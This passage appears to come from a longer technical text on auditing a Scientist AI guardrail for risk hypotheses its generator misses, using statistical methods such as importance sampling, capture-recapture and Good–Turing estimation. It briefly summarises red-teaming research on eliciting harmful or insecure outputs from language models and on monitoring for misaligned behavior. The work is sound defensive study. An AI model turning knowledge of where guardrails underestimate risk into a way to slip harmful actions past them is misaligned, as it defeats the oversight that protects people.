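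Neyman's rule requires the standard deviations, which nobody knows before the audit. Liu and colleagues estimate them from a surrogate. They run a smaller model ten times on each question and sort the questions into five groups by how much the meanings of the answers vary. They then sample more heavily from the groups where the answers vary more. This saved an average of 22.9 percent of the labeling budget compared with uniform sampling and cut the mean squared error by up to 28 percent. The estimate stays unbiased even if the surrogate is poor, as long as every group is sampled at least once.

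Their formula also limits how much a bad surrogate can skew the sampling. It adds 0.75 to each group's estimated standard deviation, which can't exceed 0.5, so, rounding aside, no group's sampling rate can be more than five thirds of another's. The invented audit sampled high-stakes actions at 42 times the rate of the last group, which makes sense only if the stakes differ that much.

An earlier method shows that the surrogate can require little compute. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, gave a model a few labeled examples and used it to choose test cases for a model ten times its size. This typically reduced estimation error by 25 to 50 percent on text classification. Liu and colleagues found that the same approach, adapted to longer answers, did no better than uniform sampling. Both groups were estimating average performance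 on benchmarks, so neither result shows how much active testing would save in a search for rare omissions.

A random reserve often misses rare errors. If only 95 of the 95,000 actions in the last group were wrongful approvals, 300 random audits would find none about 74 percent of the time. But a missing hypothesis tends to affect many similar actions. If one audit reveals that the generator never generates the hypothesis that a vendor has been compromised, the auditor can add it to every software update in the log and recompute the decisions. Any errors this reveals are worth fixing, but the extra cases should stay out of the table because the auditor didn't select them at random.

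### Reasoning backward from a harm

After choosing an action, the auditor has to think of hypotheses that the generator missed. One way is to suppose that the harm has already happened and ask how, because asking what might go wrong tends to produce the obvious answers. If the town's water became unsafe the night after the pump update, an engineer might suspect tampering, a bug that left a valve open, or a sensor that stopped reporting. In LawZero's design, an auditor could add the harm to the question's context and have the Explainer propose statements that would explain it.

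Supposing the harm changes which theories the generator should propose. By Bayes' rule, a theory's probability given that the action caused harm is proportional to its posterior weight times the harm it predicts. An ideal generator would therefore sample the three theories like this:

| Theory | Posterior weight | Predicted harm | Weight × harm | Share of draws if harm has happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
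| First | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 7% |
| Second | 0.08 | 0.005 | 0.0004 | 3% |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.012 | 90% |

An auditor who samples ten theories in the ordinary way has about an 80 percent chance of missing the third theory. If the auditor first assumes that the harm occurs, sampling just two theories reduces that chance to about 1 percent.

Starting from a supposed harm helps find theories that the generator can propose but seldom does. If the generator lacks the concept of a compromised vendor, supposing the harm won't supply it, and the auditor needs incident reports, outside experts or a different model. The search also depends on which harm it starts from, so starting from unsafe water won't lead to a hypothesis about stolen billing records.

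*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a related search for failures in a prototype of ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. A learning program controls the disturbances in a simulated encounter between aircraft. Its reward depends on how likely the disturbances are and whether they lead to a failure, so it learns to find the most likely route to a collision. The program found several categories of near collisions, which the researchers reported to the ACAS X team.

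*ASTPrompter* (2024) uses the method to find likely prompts that lead a language model to produce unsafe text, and *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies it to ships' systems. An auditor could reward a program for finding plausible statements that reverse the guardrail's decision. In the aircraft tests, though, the simulator supplied the likelihoods independently of the collision-avoidance system. If the Predictor supplied the plausibility scores, the program would learn to avoid exactly the hypotheses that the Predictor underrates, so the scores should come from a separate model.

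A search can also stay too close to its first success. *ProbeLLM* (2026) divides a fixed budget between new topics and close variations on earlier ones. An auditor who finds that an attacker could have reached the vendor's build server might use some draws on nearby hypotheses, such as a stolen signing key, and the rest on unrelated ones.

### Keeping the search from inflating the estimate

A search aimed at harm will produce mostly alarming theories. If the auditor drew from the last column of the table above and averaged the predicted harm, they would get 54 percent instead of 1.33 percent. *CART* (2026), which describes an adaptive search for failures in language models, warns that the share of tests spent on a failure does not show how common that failure is in the real world.

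Importance sampling removes the inflation by giving less weight to theories that the search favors. For k draws:

estimated harm = (1/k) × Σ (posterior weight of the theory / its chance of being drawn) × (harm it predicts)

When the auditor draws the third theory, it contributes (0.02 / 0.902) × 0.6, or 0.0133. The first theory contributes (0.90 / 0.068) × 0.001, which is also 0.0133. Every draw gives exactly the right answer, so one draw would be enough. But the auditor sets these chances by dividing each product by the total, which is the answer the audit is trying to find, so real searches can only approximate the chances.

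*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often language models give harmful answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to only 1.6 percent of 313 dangerous requests when the researchers took its single most likely answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74 percent of the requests got at least one harmful answer. To measure such rare events, they altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and reweighted the results. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling and could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

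They also mixed some of the original model's probabilities into the altered model's, so that every answer the original could give remained possible. An auditor could similarly take half the draws from the ordinary posterior and half from the search for harm. No theory's correction factor could then exceed 2, so one surprising draw couldn't dominate the estimate even if the search were badly aimed.

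None of this helps if the search never produces the hypothesis. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) amplifies rare failures to estimate how often a language model trained to write secure code still writes insecure code. The method reverses the effect of the safety training, pushes further in the same direction until failures are common, and measures the failure rate there. It then extrapolates back to the trained model, based on how the probability of each sampled failure changes with the amount of reversal. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements.

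In one task, the two reweighted estimates came to only 1.3 and 1.6 percent of the true rate, while extrapolation overestimated it by 31 percent. The amplified model never wrote any of the insecure programs that direct sampling of the trained model found. The confidence intervals did not reveal the underestimates, because they can't account for kinds of failure missing from the sample. An auditor of a theory generator could likewise report a precise total that leaves out most of the risk.

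Reweighting also requires the probability of each draw, which an outside auditor may not have. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use only a model's responses in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They draw prompts from a defined distribution, keep the fraction with the most severe responses, generate more prompts within that group, and repeat. Multiplying the fractions gives the probability of the severe behavior. With as few as 200 evaluations, they were able to estimate how often a model produces excessively long answers.

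The same approach could work on hypotheses. An auditor might keep the 10 percent that predict the most harm, generate more that meet that cutoff, and repeat both steps. If 30 percent of the third group predict harm above C, such hypotheses make up 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3 percent, of what the generator produces. As with the prompts, that probability holds only for the auditor's starting distribution.

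### Checking plausibility and recomputing the decision

An auditor who searches hard enough will always find some hypothesis that predicts harm from the action. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that optimizing for a failure can find cases too rare ever to come up in practice. If the auditor accepted every such hypothesis, the guardrail would block almost every action.

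For each hypothesis, the auditor only needs to know whether its probability is high enough to change the decision. For the third theory, that threshold is about 1.4 percent. The auditor can ask the Predictor and, separately, people or models that had no part in the search. If the Predictor gives the hypothesis more than 1.4 percent once someone names it, the omission is clear, because including the hypothesis would have reversed the guardrail's decision by its own estimate. If only the outside judges put it above 1.4 percent, the Predictor's probabilities may be wrong, and the auditor should record a possible weighting error.

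Judging hypotheses one at a time can underrate some dangers and overrate others. If the generator split the third theory into ten variants, each would fail the test even though together they would pass it. Judges might also give 1.5 percent to each of fifty rival dangers, which adds up to 75 percent and is too much if the first theory has 90 percent. So the judges should divide 100 percent among the whole list, including the reassuring hypotheses, and the auditor should group related dangers before applying the test.

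A larger search also produces more false alarms. If it turns up 1,000 far-fetched hypotheses and the judges wrongly accept 1 percent, ten will get through. A second panel could review the accepted hypotheses, mixed with ordinary ones from the generator so that the panel can't tell which came from the search.

The auditor then runs the guardrail again with the accepted hypotheses included. This is better than calculating the new estimate by hand, because the Predictor may already have accounted for part of the missing risk. Since the guardrail's estimate varies with the statements it samples, the auditor should repeat the run several times with and without the new hypotheses.

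### Forecasting the worst omission from a small audit

An audit of 1,000 actions may miss the worst omission among 100,000. Developers face a similar problem when they test a model on far fewer requests than users will send. For each test request, Jones and colleagues measured the probability that the model would respond with a given dangerous behavior. They then used the ten highest probabilities to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of requests.

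Their forecast assumes that, among the most dangerous requests, the logarithm of this probability shrinks in magnitude by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the worst request in 100 has a probability of 0.1 percent and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1 percent. The base-10 logarithm goes from −3 to −2, so it is multiplied by two thirds. If the pattern continues, the probability is about 4.6 percent for the worst request in 10,000 and 13 percent for the worst in 100,000.

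When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, the forecast for the worst request was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests. They assumed that the larger set came from the same source as the smaller one, so their tests don't cover users who change their behavior.

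An auditor could try the same thing with the amount of risk that each audit finds missing. If correcting an omission raises an estimate from 0.1 to 0.3 percent, the decision doesn't change, but recording the result helps show how quickly the size of omissions grows. Nobody seems to have tested whether omissions follow such a pattern. They might not if the small ones come from overlooked pump wear and the large ones from overlooked sabotage.

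### When to stop

The auditor needs a stopping rule for each action and another for the whole audit. The search on a single action can end once a plausible hypothesis reverses the decision, and otherwise should end after a fixed number of draws. The auditor needs 149 draws for a 95 percent chance of finding a hypothesis that comes up in 2 percent of them. If supposing that the harm occurs makes the hypothesis come up in 90 percent of draws, two draws are enough. The auditor doesn't know the true share, so the rule has to state the smallest share that the search is meant to catch.

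Fixing the size of the whole audit in advance prevents the auditor from stopping when the results look good. Suppose 1 percent of approvals are wrongful, and the operator needs 300 random audits in a row without an error. A single attempt would succeed about 5 percent of the time. If the auditor can start again after each failure, at least one of ten attempts will succeed about 40 percent of the time, even though the guardrail has not improved. The auditor can also decide in advance when to report no number at all. Reichherzer and colleagues decline to extrapolate if the amplified sample contains fewer than two failures, or if more than half of it is failures.

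An audit that finds no wrongful approvals only sets an upper limit on their rate. If 300 random audits find none, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 1 percent. Lowering the limit to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 audits with no wrongful approvals. Before checking GPT-5.4's real conversations, Williams and colleagues committed to the prediction that no new kind of misaligned behavior would occur at a rate of about 0.003 percent or more. Supporting a limit that low would take about 100,000 random cases with no such behavior.

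These limits assume that the auditor spots every wrongful approval in the sample. If the auditor finds the missing hypothesis only half the time, the error rate could still be as high as about 2 percent after 300 clean audits.

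## Estimating which harm-predicting hypotheses are missing

To know how much to trust a clean audit, the auditor has to estimate how many harm-predicting hypotheses the search missed, without a complete list to check against. Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many fish are in a lake without draining it. Some of their methods also work on the output of a theory generator, if certain assumptions hold.

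### Reference lists and hidden cases

The most direct method is to compare the generator's proposals with a list that someone else made, such as a list of causes of pump failures taken from accident records and experts. After duplicates in the list are merged, the generator's recall is the share of the list that it proposes.

Recall depends on the number of draws. If the guardrail takes ten draws for each decision, the auditor should measure recall over ten draws and then over, say, 1,000. The generator proposes an item too rarely if the item appears only in the longer run, and may be unable to propose it at all if it never appears.

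The auditor should also weight the items by the decisions they would change. Suppose the generator proposes 17 of the list's 20 items, for a recall of 85 percent. It misses a compromised vendor, a sensor that falsely reports safe water, and an operator tricked into silencing an alarm. If these three account for 17 of the list's 30 units of decision weight, the decision-weighted recall is 13/30, or 43 percent.

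*IdeaTaste* (2026), a test of AI research proposals, has an unusually thorough reference list. It compares 300 proposals per setting with every 2026 paper in a field (1,136 to 5,188 papers). The list is the same for every model, so their scores have the same denominator. Lists of harms will be much less complete. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that scientific publications leave out failed attempts and unwritten practical know-how. Accident records probably have similar gaps. The generator has also probably seen many of the same records in training, so its recall will be highest for well-known dangers.

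Hiding known cases from the generator makes the test harder. The auditor picks an incident that happened after the generator's training data ends, reconstructs what people knew the day before, and checks whether the generator proposes the cause. *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (2026) uses a similar cut-off, generating theories from knowledge available up to June 2025 and testing their predictions against papers from the next six months.

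Removing every hint of the answer takes care. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave language models the puzzle and background from scientists' preprints, withheld the scientists' hypotheses, and compared the models' hypotheses with them. Because a reworded hypothesis can easily remain in the background, they built a paraphrase detector, set its threshold using 20,000 deliberate rewordings, and discarded any case that contained a match. Incident reports need at least as much cleaning, because their writers knew the cause when they chose which details to include.

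Suitable incidents are also scarce. If the generator proposes the true cause in 16 of 20 incidents, the 95 percent confidence interval for its recall is 56 to 94 percent.

### Two independent lists

An auditor with two lists of hypotheses can estimate how many are on neither. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture. They catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many animals in a second catch are marked.

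Suppose one generator proposes 30 harm-predicting hypotheses and another proposes 24, and 18 are on both lists. The first generator found 18 of the second one's 24, or 75 percent. If it also found 75 percent of all the hypotheses there are, its 30 imply a total of 40. In general,

total ≈ (length of list 1 × length of list 2) / number on both lists

Together the lists contain 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different hypotheses, so if the total is about 40, about four are missing from both. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) traces the formula to Petersen in 1896 and Lincoln in 1930. Chapman's later correction gives 39.8 instead of 40, with a standard error of about 2.8, so the true total could plausibly be from 36 to about 45.

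Software engineers use the same method to decide whether to keep inspecting a document for defects. According to *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017), with two inspectors the method needs only three counts: the defects that only the first found, that only the second found, and that both found. (For the generators, these counts are 12, 6 and 18.) But *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable estimates.

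The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make a hypothesis any more likely to be on the other. Two language models trained on much the same text will violate this assumption. Suppose there are 60 harm-predicting hypotheses, and each generator has an 80 percent chance of proposing each of the 30 that are widely discussed and a 20 percent chance of proposing each of the 30 that are obscure. Each list will have about 30 hypotheses, with about 20 in common, and the formula gives a total of about 44. The two lists together contain about 40, so the auditor would conclude that four or five are missing when the real number is about 20.

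Even more hypotheses could be missing. The lists of 30 and 24 would not change if there were another 40 that neither generator could propose.

Researchers had this problem when they estimated the size of the web. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* recounts that Lawrence and Giles based their 1998 estimate on the overlap between six search engines. They noted that dependence between the engines inflated the overlap, which made their estimate a lower bound. A later analysis that allowed for some pages being easier to find than others gave an estimate about 2.5 times as high.

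The estimated total can also be too large if the auditor tells the second generator to avoid the first one's ideas, because this shrinks the overlap between their lists. Adding a third or fourth list helps the auditor detect some kinds of dependence, but a hypothesis that every generator misses for the same reason doesn't affect any of the overlaps.

### How alike language models' hypotheses are

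Using models from different companies may do little to make the lists independent. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 models from four companies for new hypotheses that would extend each of 50 materials papers and 52 biology papers. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. For the materials papers, answers from different companies' models averaged 0.64, compared with 0.72 for repeated answers from a single model. For the biology papers, the figures were 0.69 and 0.76.

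They also calculated an effective number of distinct hypotheses, in which near-duplicates count for less than one each. For the materials papers, ten hypotheses from one model counted as 2.9 distinct ones, and ten from ten different models counted as only 3.6. An auditor who bought access to nine more models would therefore have gained less than one distinct hypothesis. Some of the similarity among hypotheses may come from the task, since every model had read the same paper.

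Bao and colleagues tested 26 models and found no evidence that those from the same company were more alike. But models that don't reason before answering gave a narrow range of similar hypotheses, while reasoning models differed more from one another and from people.

All 26 models also proposed null hypotheses, which claim that something has no effect, less often than scientists did. A guardrail may need null hypotheses such as "The vendor's malware scan does nothing against this kind of tampering" to predict harm. But the scientists worked in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, so the gap might not carry over to safety.

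Variety can shrink within a session too. In *Report2Alpha-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on investment research, deepseek-v4.1-flash was down to an average of six hypotheses by round 6, while gpt-6.1-sol still had about 15. An auditor should therefore start a fresh session for each draw.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends designing for diversity by using different data, priors, representations and search procedures. But even a list that engineers write before seeing the generator's output isn't fully independent, because the engineers and the models have learned from many of the same accidents.

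### Good–Turing estimation

An auditor with only one generator and no reference list can still learn something from how often its proposals repeat. Suppose 12 hypotheses appear exactly once in 200 draws. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next draw will be a new hypothesis is

hypotheses seen exactly once / number of draws = 12 / 200 = 6 percent

We can see why by comparing each of the 200 draws with the other 199. For 12 of them, the same hypothesis doesn't appear among the others. A draw is therefore new to the other 199 about 6 percent of the time, and the 201st should be new to the first 200 about as often. Alan Turing devised the formula while working to break the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (Chang, Grabchak and Zhang, 2025), Turing had a simple justification for it, but Good forgot the details.

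If 2 of those 12 hypotheses predict harm, the chance that a single draw produces a harm-predicting hypothesis the auditor has never seen is about 2/200, or 1 percent. This follows from the same argument, with all the reassuring hypotheses lumped into one category. A guardrail that takes ten draws per decision would then come across at least one of these unseen harm-predicting hypotheses in about one decision out of ten, and would omit all of them in the other nine.

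The same counts give a rough estimate of how many hypotheses remain unseen. Chao's estimator divides the square of the number seen once by twice the number seen twice. If 12 hypotheses appeared once and 6 appeared twice, the estimate is 144/12, or 12 unseen hypotheses. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which uses Chao's method, notes that it tends to underestimate.

### The error range

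With only 200 draws, the 6 percent is quite uncertain. One of the confidence intervals that Chang and colleagues compare is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(number seen once + 2 × number seen twice) / number of draws

With 12 harm-predicting hypotheses seen once and 6 seen twice, the interval runs from about 1.2 to 10.8 percent. When the square root is below 2, the recommended interval is based on the Poisson distribution, which suits small counts better. If two harm-predicting hypotheses appear once and none appears twice, that interval runs from about 0.1 to 3.6 percent. Even if no harm-predicting hypothesis appears exactly once, it extends to 1.8 percent.

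These intervals are approximations, and an interval guaranteed to hold for every possible generator is far wider. The guarantee in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) works out to plus or minus 36 percentage points for 200 draws at 95 percent confidence. Narrowing it to one point would take about 260,000 draws. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) measures the typical error for the least favorable generator, which is 5 to 6 points at 200 draws, almost as large as the estimate. If the unseen share is tiny, the estimate's relative error can be large however many draws the auditor takes. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator avoids this without an assumption about the distribution.

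The estimate is even less reliable when the sample is very small. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a language model answers the same question 15 times. The answers have six different meanings, three of which appear only once, so the estimate is 3/15, or 20 percent. That happens to be close to the assumed true value of 21 percent, but one more or one fewer meaning that appeared once would have changed the estimate by almost 7 percentage points. The paper's method moves the estimate toward 50 percent when the counts are unreliable.

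As with the audit as a whole, an ordinary interval is invalid if the tester stops when the estimate looks low enough. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, derive an upper limit on the chance that the next session shows a new kind of failure. The limit stays valid however often the tester checks it. They tried it on records of about 5,000 coding-agent sessions, sorting the failures into 538 kinds. On average, it took about 3,000 sessions to show that the chance was below 10 percent. Showing that it was below 1 percent would take many more.

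That limit treats a trivial failure and a disaster alike. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) define a version that multiplies the probability of each poorly covered state by its consequences. An auditor could estimate something similar by adding up the decision weights of the hypotheses seen once and dividing by the number of draws. If the two harm-predicting hypotheses have weights of 0.3 and 5 and the other ten have weights of 0, the estimate is about 0.027 per draw. Nearly all of that comes from the hypothesis with a weight of 5, so a single draw could change the estimate greatly. Li, Hays and colleagues add that if an extremely unlikely event can cause unlimited harm, no amount of sampling can put a limit on the expected harm.

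### When two wordings state one hypothesis

All these methods count hypotheses, so their results depend on when the auditor treats two proposals as the same. If every wording counts as a new hypothesis, almost every hypothesis appears only once and the Good–Turing estimate approaches 100 percent. If the auditor merges too many proposals, the estimate falls toward zero.

Suppose the two harm-predicting hypotheses seen once are "an attacker stole the vendor's signing key" and "someone bribed an engineer at the vendor", and the generator has already proposed other kinds of tampering several times. If the auditor counts all tampering as one hypothesis, no harm-predicting hypothesis appears exactly once, and the estimate drops from 1 percent to zero. Pal and colleagues note that merging categories can only lower the estimate of how much a sample leaves uncovered. When they divided people's movements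 in wearable-sensor data into 78 categories instead of 14, the estimate rose.

The matching is easier where an outside catalog exists. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, estimated how many theorems and diseases language models could name. They asked for names repeatedly, discarded any they couldn't verify, merged those that led to the same reference page or disease code, and extrapolated from how often each remaining item appeared. ChatGPT-4o named 702 verified theorems, and they estimated that it could name 1,189 in total.

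There is no such catalog of the ways a pump can fail. A program can compare the meanings of two sentences numerically, but it may score "the update was tampered with" and "the update was not tampered with" as close matches. Li, Hays and colleagues suggest a more practical test: a failure is new if the fixes already in place would not deal with it. Applied to a hypothesis generator, this means two wordings count as one hypothesis if the same repair would make the generator produce both. The auditor should also check that the two wordings predict about the same harm and that the same evidence would count for or against them. The auditor should write the rule down before sampling, have people who don't know the running total apply it, and report the estimate for both a fine and a coarse grouping.

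Removing duplicate hypotheses doesn't guarantee variety. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) found that deduplication increased the number of unique hypotheses, but that uniqueness alone did not capture how much their meanings varied.

If each run of the generator returns several hypotheses, the auditor should treat the whole run as one draw, since hypotheses on the same list influence one another. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (2019) shows that the Good-Turing formula keeps the same form in this case, but the result is the expected number of new hypotheses in the next run, which can be more than one.

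### Hypotheses the generator would never propose

Good–Turing estimation covers only hypotheses the generator would eventually propose. Suppose a generator gives the same five reassuring hypotheses 40 times each in 200 draws. None appears exactly once, so the estimated probability of drawing an unseen hypothesis is zero, even though the generator has never proposed tampering. By this measure, it looks better than a generator that is still producing new hypotheses.

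The estimate also doesn't measure how probable the unseen hypotheses are given the evidence. How often the generator proposes a hypothesis matches that hypothesis's posterior probability only if the generator samples from the posterior. A hypothesis that comes up once in 1,000 draws might have a posterior probability of 10 percent.

*HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured recall directly, using puzzles for which a computer can list every hypothesis that fits the evidence. In one type of puzzle, the model proposes diagrams of what causes what. When 160 diagrams fit the evidence, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 proposed only valid diagrams but found 58 to 72 percent of the 160. Much of the shortfall came from repeating diagrams.

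Drawing more samples didn't reliably improve recall. On a harder set of logic puzzles, tripling the number of samples raised Claude Opus 4's recall by 1.8 points but lowered GPT-4o's by 1.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 9.9. In a separate test on logic puzzles, none of seven models found any of the more complex hypotheses. When Chen and colleagues asked for hypotheses at each level of complexity in turn, four of the seven found some, though the best found only 17 percent. Newer models may well do better, but a hypothesis that describes a multi-step attack is complex, so an auditor might ask the generator for such hypotheses separately.

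### Unconceived alternatives

In the 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*, Kyle Stanford argued that scientists, too, have repeatedly missed theories that later scientists adopted, even though those theories fitted the evidence of the time about as well as the accepted ones. *Conceiving the Inconceivable* (Buonocore, Margoni and Pero, 2023) restates his conclusion that today's scientists are very unlikely to have exhausted the plausible alternatives when their predecessors did not. If so, the fact that a theory is the best available is not much reason to think it true. The same applies to a guardrail that distributes belief among the hypotheses it has.

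One objection is that Stanford's examples show individual scientists failing to think of alternatives, while science as a whole may do better. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, considers two replies to this objection and finds neither convincing. The objection is less reassuring for AI, because much of science's ability to correct itself comes from people who think differently. Bisht and colleagues argue that consulting more AI systems is unlikely to provide the same correction, because their hypotheses are so similar.

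Ruhmkorff also argues that the history of science doesn't show that plausible alternatives are missing in any particular field today. But *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* (2019) accepts that people who believe current theories still need evidence that no such alternatives remain, and suggests that science may provide it in the long run. An operator who wants to rely on a guardrail seems to need the same kind of evidence much sooner.

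Hidden cases can supply some of that evidence. If the generator failed to propose the true cause of 8 out of 40 past incidents with software updates, it has a 20 percent failure rate for that kind of action, regardless of the history of physics. Magnus (2009) defends Stanford's argument partly because it explains why science falls short when it does, and thinks the best account will be skeptical about some theories and not others. An auditor should keep a separate record for each kind of action, since a generator might reliably propose the causes of pump failures but often miss sabotage.

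A past mistake belongs in that record only if the generator never proposed the true cause. If the generator proposed it and the Predictor gave it too little weight, the guardrail made a weighting error. Frost-Arnold similarly points out in *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?* that Stanford can't use cases where scientists had already thought of the theory that later won.

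Devitt (2009), in *Are Unconceived Alternatives a Problem for Scientific Realism?*, treats Stanford's argument as a version of an older argument that current theories are probably false because so many successful past theories turned out to be false. Arguments from past failures weaken when the method changes, so the auditor should rerun the hidden cases whenever the developers retrain the generator, and replace any that may have entered its training data.

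Another reply to Stanford is that people can believe part of a theory without accepting all of it. This suggests a partial remedy for a guardrail, which is to include broad hypotheses. The hypothesis "someone outside the utility can control the pumps" covers many routes that nobody has imagined, and it may predict enough harm to block an action without naming any of them. But the Predictor might give it too little weight, just as people shown a pruned fault tree greatly underestimated how much belonged under "all other problems".

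Hidden cases can't reveal every missing hypothesis, because they include only incidents that somebody has explained, and the explanation may be wrong. If saboteurs damaged a pump and the investigators blamed wear, the auditor would give the generator credit for proposing wear, even if it never proposed sabotage.

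## Measuring whether risk estimates are too low

An auditor can measure whether the guardrail's risk estimates are too low without knowing which hypotheses are missing. The basic measure is the signed error, which is the estimate minus a reference value. If the guardrail estimates a risk at 0.13 percent and the reference is 1.33 percent, the signed error is −1.2 percentage points. Negative errors are more dangerous than positive ones because they may let a harmful action through. The guardrail is biased downward if its signed errors are negative on average. For small risks, it also helps to record the ratio of the estimate to the reference. An error of 1.2 points hardly matters when the risk is 50 percent, but in this example it makes the estimate about a tenth of the reference.

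### Too low compared with what?

A risk estimate can be too low compared with the exact posterior, which is the probability that perfect reasoning would give from the same prior and evidence, or compared with the rate at which harm happens in the world. In LawZero's 2026 design, Bengio and colleagues write Pₙ for the posterior after n observations and P* for the unknown process that produces events. They train the Predictor toward Pₙ, so more computing power brings it closer to Pₙ but not necessarily to P*. Their definition of a dangerous Predictor also uses the probability of harm under Pₙ.

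The total error is the sum of two parts:

estimate − true risk = (estimate − exact posterior) + (exact posterior − true risk)

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that an attacker controls a vendor. If an attacker does, each of the vendor's updates has a 40 percent chance of causing harm; otherwise the updates are harmless. The exact posterior probability that the next update causes harm is 2 percent, so a guardrail's estimate of 2 percent contains no reasoning error. But if an attacker does control the vendor, the true risk is 40 percent, so the estimate is 20 times too low, and only better evidence could have corrected it.

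Outcomes can also make a bad guardrail look good. A guardrail with no hypothesis about attackers would put the risk at zero, 2 points below the posterior. Nineteen times out of twenty there is no attacker, no update causes harm, and the record seems to confirm the estimate. An auditor therefore needs tests against both references:

| Test | What the auditor compares the estimate with |
|---|---|
| Exact calculation in a small world | The exact posterior, and the true risk in that world |
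| Adding a found hypothesis | The guardrail's own estimate with a longer list |
| Taking more samples | The guardrail's own estimate with less sampling error |
| Past cases with hidden outcomes | Harm in the real world |

Nobody seems to have published results from these tests on a Scientist AI, so the numbers for them below are worked examples.

### Exact answers in small worlds

In a small enough world, a computer can calculate the exact posterior, as it could for the exploding bandit. An auditor might build a simulated water utility out of 12 yes-or-no facts, such as whether an outsider has the vendor's signing key. That gives 2¹², or 4,096, possible states, and a program can weigh each one against the evidence. The auditor describes the same evidence to the guardrail in words and subtracts the exact probability from the guardrail's estimate. The auditor also chooses which state is real,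 and so knows the true risk as well.

Grouping results the wrong way can make a good guardrail look biased. Suppose a tenth of the simulated updates carry a 40 percent risk, the rest carry 0.1 percent, and no evidence distinguishes them. The exact posterior is then 4.1 percent for every update. If the auditor looks only at the dangerous tenth, even the exact posterior looks about ten times too low. To find mistakes in reasoning, the auditor should group the updates by their exact posterior.

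A good score in a small world doesn't prove much, because a generator that proposes all 12 facts about a toy utility may still lack concepts it would need for a real one. But a downward bias in such a simple world would be a bad sign.

Another check works outside small worlds. Bengio and colleagues point out that a statement such as "the exact posterior probability of harm is below 1 percent" is a mathematical claim, true or false given the prior and the data, so an auditor can ask the Predictor how likely it is to be true. If the Predictor estimates the probability of harm at 0.5 percent but gives only a 60 percent chance that the exact posterior is below 1 percent, the operator has a reason to keep a wider margin. For future work, Bengio and colleagues suggest building an explicit estimator of the Predictor's error, so that the Guardrail's threshold could adapt to it.

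### Adding a hypothesis and recording the change

The auditor can also measure the effect of a missing hypothesis they have found by adding it and rerunning the guardrail, which is called an insertion test. They record both how far the risk estimate moves and whether the verdict changes, because the two can differ. With a 1 percent threshold, a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 percent uses up most of the margin without changing the verdict, while a rise from 0.95 to 1.05 percent is tiny but changes it.

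The exact posterior does not depend on which possibilities are named, so if naming one changes an estimate by more than sampling noise, the estimate was wrong either before or after. If estimates usually rise when auditors add plausible dangers, they were probably too low before.

Alarming words alone might also raise the Predictor's estimate, so the test needs controls. The auditor could insert a danger to another town's pumps, or one that the evidence rules out. Suppose 50 real findings raise the average estimate from 0.4 to 1.1 percent, and 50 controls raise it from 0.4 to 0.6 percent. About 0.5 of the 0.7 percentage points then come from what the findings add, and the rest from the alarming wording.

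The auditor can also run the test in reverse, by deleting a hypothesis that the generator proposed. In the three-theory example, the full estimate is 1.33 percent. Deleting the third theory lowers it to 0.13 percent if the Predictor recovers none of the missing risk. If the estimate falls only to 0.7 percent, the Predictor has recovered about 47 percent of the missing risk.

Insertion tests measure only the effect of hypotheses that somebody has found, so the real shortfall may be larger.

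### Why an unbiased sampler is usually too low

A guardrail that samples theories in proportion to their posterior weight gives an unbiased estimate, meaning that its average over many runs is correct, but most runs can still give an estimate that is too low. The third theory has a weight of 0.02, so 20 independent draws miss it with probability 0.98²⁰, or 67 percent. In those runs the estimate is about 0.13 percent, a tenth of the correct value of 1.33 percent, and the guardrail allows the action. In 27 percent of runs the theory comes up once, and the estimate is 3.1 percent. In the other 6 percent it comes up at least twice, and the estimate is 6 percent or more. The average over all runs is 1.33 percent.

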